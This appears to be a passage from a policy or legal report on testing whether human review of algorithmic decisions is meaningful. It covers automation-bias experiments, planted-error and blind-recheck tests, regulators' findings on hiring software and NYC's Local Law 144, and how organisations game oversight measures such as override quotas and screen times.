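Withholding the output at random measures the software's influence more directly. For each flagged case, a computer randomly decides whether the reviewer sees the score, so the two groups of cases should otherwise be alike. Suppose reviewers find fraud in 190 of 200 cases when they see the score, and in 110 of 200 when they don't. Seeing the score raised the rate from 55% to 95%, or by 40 percentage points, give or take 8. For a court deciding whether a bank "draws strongly" on a credit score, a result like this would be much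 better evidence than a contract forbidding the bank to do so. It would not show which group of decisions was more accurate, since the score may have alerted reviewers to real fraud.

Officers who know that every claim in the queue was flagged have in effect seen the software's output, even if the score is hidden. The tester can therefore mix in unflagged claims without marking them. If officers find fraud in 96% of 450 flagged claims and 80% of 50 randomly chosen unflagged ones, they are probably treating a place in the queue as proof of fraud. If they review well, the unflagged claims also show how much fraud the software misses.

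Both methods affect real people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that presenting an output differently can change the decision, and that organisations must still treat people equally. An organisation can reduce the problem by revealing the score after the officer has recorded her decision and letting her reconsider before anything takes effect. For unflagged cases, officers should use only records the office already holds, and a second officer should check any decision that goes against the person.

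### How often professionals catch a wrong recommendation

The best-known experiment is an older mammogram study that the EDPS cites. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that when suggestions in that study were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

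More recent results are less dramatic. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions on cases that the AI had got wrong. They were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% with the AI's advice. Both estimates are uncertain by about 14 points either way, although the difference was statistically significant. The clinicians would therefore have made most of their mistakes even without the AI's advice. An office that plants errors should also give some of the same files to reviewers without the output, to measure how many mistakes they make unaided.

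In another medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 29 others, the advice led them to correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so it does not measure how often the experts accepted wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong answer, but when they did, it seemed to make their estimates less accurate.

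*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to the test an office would run. The researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the errors that added a false problem (51%) than of those that left out a real one (40%). But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%). This is not necessarily a failure, since experts whose own ratings were already right had no reason to change them. Still, a test of human review should record the officer's final decision, because doubting a flag doesn't help the tenant if the officer confirms it anyway.

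The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on discrimination, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. They told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

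The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided without AI slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. In its summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their override rate would have made them look very independent, and only the comparison with people who had no AI revealed its influence. The experiment is limited because the "job" was adding up numbers and the "loan" was a game with a few euros at stake. No individual recommendation counted as right or wrong either, so the experiment could not measure how often participants caught errors.

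Participants' motivation may partly explain why results differ between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, followed incorrect advice, compared with 9.0% of the general public. But an expert in a hurry may behave more like an online worker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

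These rates differ too much, and measure too many different things, for any one of them to serve as an estimate for a particular office. A claimant can cite the studies to show that even professionals miss errors, but not to show how many errors the city's officers missed.

### Why courts have had no such test to rely on

In the disputes over Uber, Foodinho and the Austrian job centres, courts and regulators examined descriptions, records and training, but none appears to have ordered or relied on a test with planted errors.

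The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, may have come closest to requiring such a test. In its response to the regulator, the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) acknowledged the concern that human intervention after its automated selections was not always meaningful, or that it could not yet prove that it was. In August 2025 the regulator asked it for a plan by 1 December to examine its selection tools, including this point. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, the explanatory note to that request, refers to the regulator's guidance on human intervention. The tax authority could therefore have chosen mystery shopping, but the request does not seem to require it.

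A test that begins after the tenant sues does not show how officers worked when they confirmed her flag, because they now know a judge will examine their work. The city has results from the right period only if it was already running tests. Even then, a detection rate of 75% would not show whether the tenant's officer was careful with her file.

Organisations also have a reason not to test. A claimant's lawyer would ask for a result showing that reviewers caught only 20% of planted errors, and an organisation that has never run a test has no such result to hand over. American discovery mostly covers evidence that already exists. In Europe, the accountability principle gives organisations a reason to collect test results, and a data protection authority could probably order a test under its power to make a controller change how it processes data. But no law sets a pass mark, so the parties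 could still disagree about whether catching 60% of the errors was good enough.

Blind review of closed files would be easier for a court to order than planted errors, because it deceives nobody and puts no current claimant at risk. In the UnitedHealth case, independent doctors could decide a random sample of old requests using only the records available at the time, without seeing nH Predict's forecast or the insurer's decision. If they approved far more care than the insurer had, UnitedHealth would have to explain the difference.

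## Where compliance on paper fails

A blind review takes days of experienced officers' time. An authority with fewer resources may ask only for documents, and the tenant's city could hand over a full set. The set might include an impact assessment stating that officers check every flag, a policy that lets them reject flags, a training attendance list, the data protection officer's approval, and a log with a confirmation for every case. All of these could be genuine even if no officer had opened a file all year.

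Most of these documents come from people who never review a case. A lawyer wrote the policy on what officers should do, and a trainer recorded who attended the training. Both did so before the officers saw any of the disputed flags.

Such documents are therefore very weak evidence of real review. Suppose that 95% of offices with real human review have a written policy, and so do 90% of offices without it. An inspector who starts out 50% sure that an office's review is real should be only about 51% sure after finding a policy. A missing policy is stronger evidence, and should lower her estimate to about 33%. Checking documents is a reasonable way to find badly organised offices, but a well-organised office that reviews nothing will pass.

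### What British employers believed about their own hiring

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (31 March 2026) is based on evidence that over 30 employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding was that many employers that automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions".

Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO thought their software only supported decisions. They said they required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose by hand who went through to the next stage. But they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom, and in some cases nobody intervened in those rejections.

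Two of the ICO's examples could produce nearly identical paperwork, with the same policy and the same training certificates. The manager who only glanced at the red candidates had the right training and could have opened everyone's answers. In the other example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, considers other information such as CVs, and then decides. The ICO counts only the recruiter's work as meaningful human involvement in every decision. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector would have to find out whose answers the manager and the recruiter had opened, or watch them work.

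According to the law firm DLA Piper, the ICO also found that many employers' impact assessments lacked the detail the law requires.

The ICO stressed that its findings came from voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", so they don't show how common the problem is among British employers. It could well be worse among those that did not volunteer, since a company that suspects its own practices has less reason to talk to a regulator. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

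The ICO now expects employers throughout the economy to compare their hiring with these findings and either carry out real reviews or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. It also wants the companies that build the tools to reconsider how they design and market them. DLA Piper sees this as a strong signal that enforcement may follow, and predicts that many employers with large numbers of applicants will accept that their decisions are automated. Candidates might benefit more from this than from a nominal review, because employers would have to tell them about the automation and let them request human intervention.

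### New York's law on hiring software

An employer can avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which does not require human review, by claiming that people make its decisions. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer using such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

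Each employer judges for itself whether its software fits this definition. Two companies could use the same product, and the law would apply only to the one that gives the score more weight than any other criterion. Neither has to prove how its recruiters use the score.

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. A missing audit could mean that the employer used no automated hiring software, that it had decided the law did not apply, or that it was breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The students may have missed some notices, since they did not apply for jobs and a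 few employers may notify only applicants.

A larger search also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They located 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Even a thorough bias audit would be weak evidence of human review. It compares how the software treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups but does not show whether a recruiter looked at anyone's application. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect.

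In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews, but its staff had not used it.

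The department had also checked the wrong companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that all 32 were on the list because they had published an audit. Checking them could not find an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not cover it.

Complaints might have exposed such employers, but few complaints got through. The Comptroller's staff rang the city's general helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

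The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and software demonstrations, which could reveal far more about human review than a published audit. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It will therefore probably continue to miss employers that publish nothing.

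Sources seem to disagree about how much the department could do. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller found that it may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Both could be right if the department may read employers' websites without a complaint but can't force employers to hand over internal records.

### Why courts accept symbols of compliance

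The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in her 2016 book *Working Law*, where she asked why so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, summarises her answer. The Act banned discrimination without defining it, so personnel managers and company lawyers worked out what compliance meant, and they concentrated on avoiding lawsuits. Companies wrote policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaints boards, but they could still give the officers no power and reject every complaint.

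Edelman found that judges came to trust these arrangements in stages. Judges first mentioned them, then treated them as relevant evidence, and in some cases finally accepted their mere existence as proof that the company had not discriminated.

*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that encourage this: ambiguous law, no clear measures of outcome, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. At least the first two apply to human review, since "meaningful" has no full definition and no agreed measure.

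Waldman argues that the same thing is happening in privacy law. Of 13 privacy compliance professionals he interviewed, 11 agreed with an executive who told him that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". The sample is small, and an honest organisation would keep a log for the same reason. His Facebook example is more troubling. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to undergo privacy assessments every two years. The assessors relied on statements from the company's officers instead of investigating, and Waldman writes that this let Facebook lie to the agency routinely. The attestations that Alabama accepts from health insurers carry a similar risk.

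Courts dealing with human review have been less willing to accept compliance on paper than Edelman's theory might predict. An Austrian court accepted the job centres' guidelines and training, but a higher court set that judgment aside. Uber's description of its procedure did not satisfy the Amsterdam court of appeal.

### Reviewers who are there to take the blame

A nominal reviewer can be useful to an organisation even if she never changes a decision. Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control* for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp the results. One example is the driver of a partly self-driving car. She needs about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, so she can do little in a sudden emergency. Wagner argues that she is there to reassure the public and to be liable for an accident.

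Wagner sees the same pattern in police searches of air passengers. Software picks out people from booking records and social media, and officers decide whether to search them. Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead, partly because police use the searches to test whether the software is right. Yet officers are personally liable for mistakes, while the developers are not. His evidence for how officers behave is thin and comes mainly from conversations with people who know the field.

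Wagner argues that the more liability a reviewer bears if something goes wrong, the more likely it is that the organisation employs her to absorb it. This is one of his seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation, and it helps with reading an organisation's documents. For example, a policy that makes officers personally responsible for every flag they confirm mainly protects their managers if the officers have 12 seconds for each flag, even though it may look like strict oversight.

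Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 human oversight policies from around the world and compared what they expect of reviewers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies make flawed software look safe to use. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to use it.

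Wagner wants reviewers to disagree with the software regularly, but Green thinks calling for more overrides is the wrong remedy, because people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. If officials don't trust software without frequent corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and would let it use the software only after public review and approval. Under such a rule, the tenant's city might have had to test its officers with planted errors before it flagged anyone.

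Green's view of reviewers may be too pessimistic, since experimental results vary a lot. He accepts that some methods help, such as asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before showing them the software's output. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and argues that the right has failed in all its purposes, from accurate decisions to human dignity. These arguments are mainly reasons to change the law. To win her case, the tenant needs evidence about the officers who handled her claim, and showing that human review usually fails isn't enough.

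### What records can still do

Supporters of record-keeping can reply that others can check a written claim. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue that impact assessments can be used to evaluate human review continuously and so help an organisation demonstrate that the review is meaningful, though they concede that human intervention is "not a panacea". An assessment would be useful evidence if it contained review times, detection rates and an explanation of each change, but not if it only promised "appropriate human oversight".

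Records also let someone else repeat the check later. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems that the city had missed, but they could do so only because the employers had published their audits.

False statements are easier to expose once they are in writing. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, promised to recheck every certified company each year. Waldman notes that the FTC sued it in 2014 for skipping some of those checks. Foodinho's written answers to the Italian regulator became evidence against it when the exported database contradicted them.

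Comparing a statement about human review with the log works only if the statement is specific enough to be false. It is easy to check whether "officers open the list of protected addresses before confirming a flag for a missing address", but almost impossible to disprove that "officers meaningfully review every flag". An authority that receives a vague statement should ask for a specific one in writing before it asks for the log.

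Having to write such things down may also change what an organisation does. *Null Compliance* suggests that New York's law is most likely to help by making employers discuss what their software does and whether they need it. One employer told the researchers it had chosen not to use such software for jobs in the city.

### How organisations game the measures

Measurements tend to become less reliable once people use them to make decisions, especially near a threshold. *Null Compliance* cites research on this in education and scientific publishing, and studies of companies and their auditors reporting false air pollution figures.

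New York's bias audits may be another example, because the published figures could all be accurate and still mislead. The audits divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

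An override quota would be easy to game. Suppose a regulator investigates any office that rejects fewer than 5% of flags, and the city tells its officers to meet that figure. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 flags are wrong. If officers reject 50 of the 1,000 at random, they will on average correct five mistakes, miss 95 and let 45 correctly flagged claims through. The office meets the quota, but a wrongly flagged tenant is hardly better off. Officers could also reject flags on the smallest claims, where a wrong rejection costs the city least, or reject a flag one day and restore it the next.

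Minimum screen times have the same weakness. If the software enables the "confirm" button after 60 seconds, an officer with 400 flags needs six hours and 40 minutes to deal with them one at a time. If she opens ten files at once and waits, she can finish in 40 minutes, and the log will still show at least a minute for every file. Many review times just above 60 seconds would be a warning sign, but not proof, because an officer who reads a simple file properly in 20 seconds also has to wait for the button.

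Keeping the thresholds secret would make gaming harder, but organisations need to know what the law expects of them. It is usually better to compare each measure with something that the same shortcut would not improve:

| Measure | How to meet it without reviewing | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reject flags at random, or only harmless ones | A blind recheck of both rejected and confirmed flags |
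| Time per case | Wait, or open several files at once | Overlapping sessions, documents opened, and file length |
| Written reasons | Copy them or let software write them | The officer's own notes from before the draft, and the documents she opened |
| Training record | Click through the slides | Detection of planted errors that the training did not cover |
| Few successful appeals | Make appealing difficult | A recheck of cases in which nobody appealed |

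The blind recheck is particularly hard to cheat. If officers reject flags at random, wrong flags should be about equally common among those they reject and those they confirm. If an outside expert rechecks 100 of each and finds ten wrong flags in both groups, the officers were probably guessing, but if she finds 70 among the rejected flags and five among the confirmed ones, they could tell the difference. To fake that second result, they would have to know which flags were wrong, which normally requires reading the files.

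Records that different people control, such as the officer's reasons, the supplier's log and the telephone bill, are also harder to falsify together.

An authority can make some of these comparisons in a short inspection if it chooses the cases itself. If officers left one file in ten unopened, a random sample of 30 cases has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those files. The sample should come from the months before the authority announced its visit.
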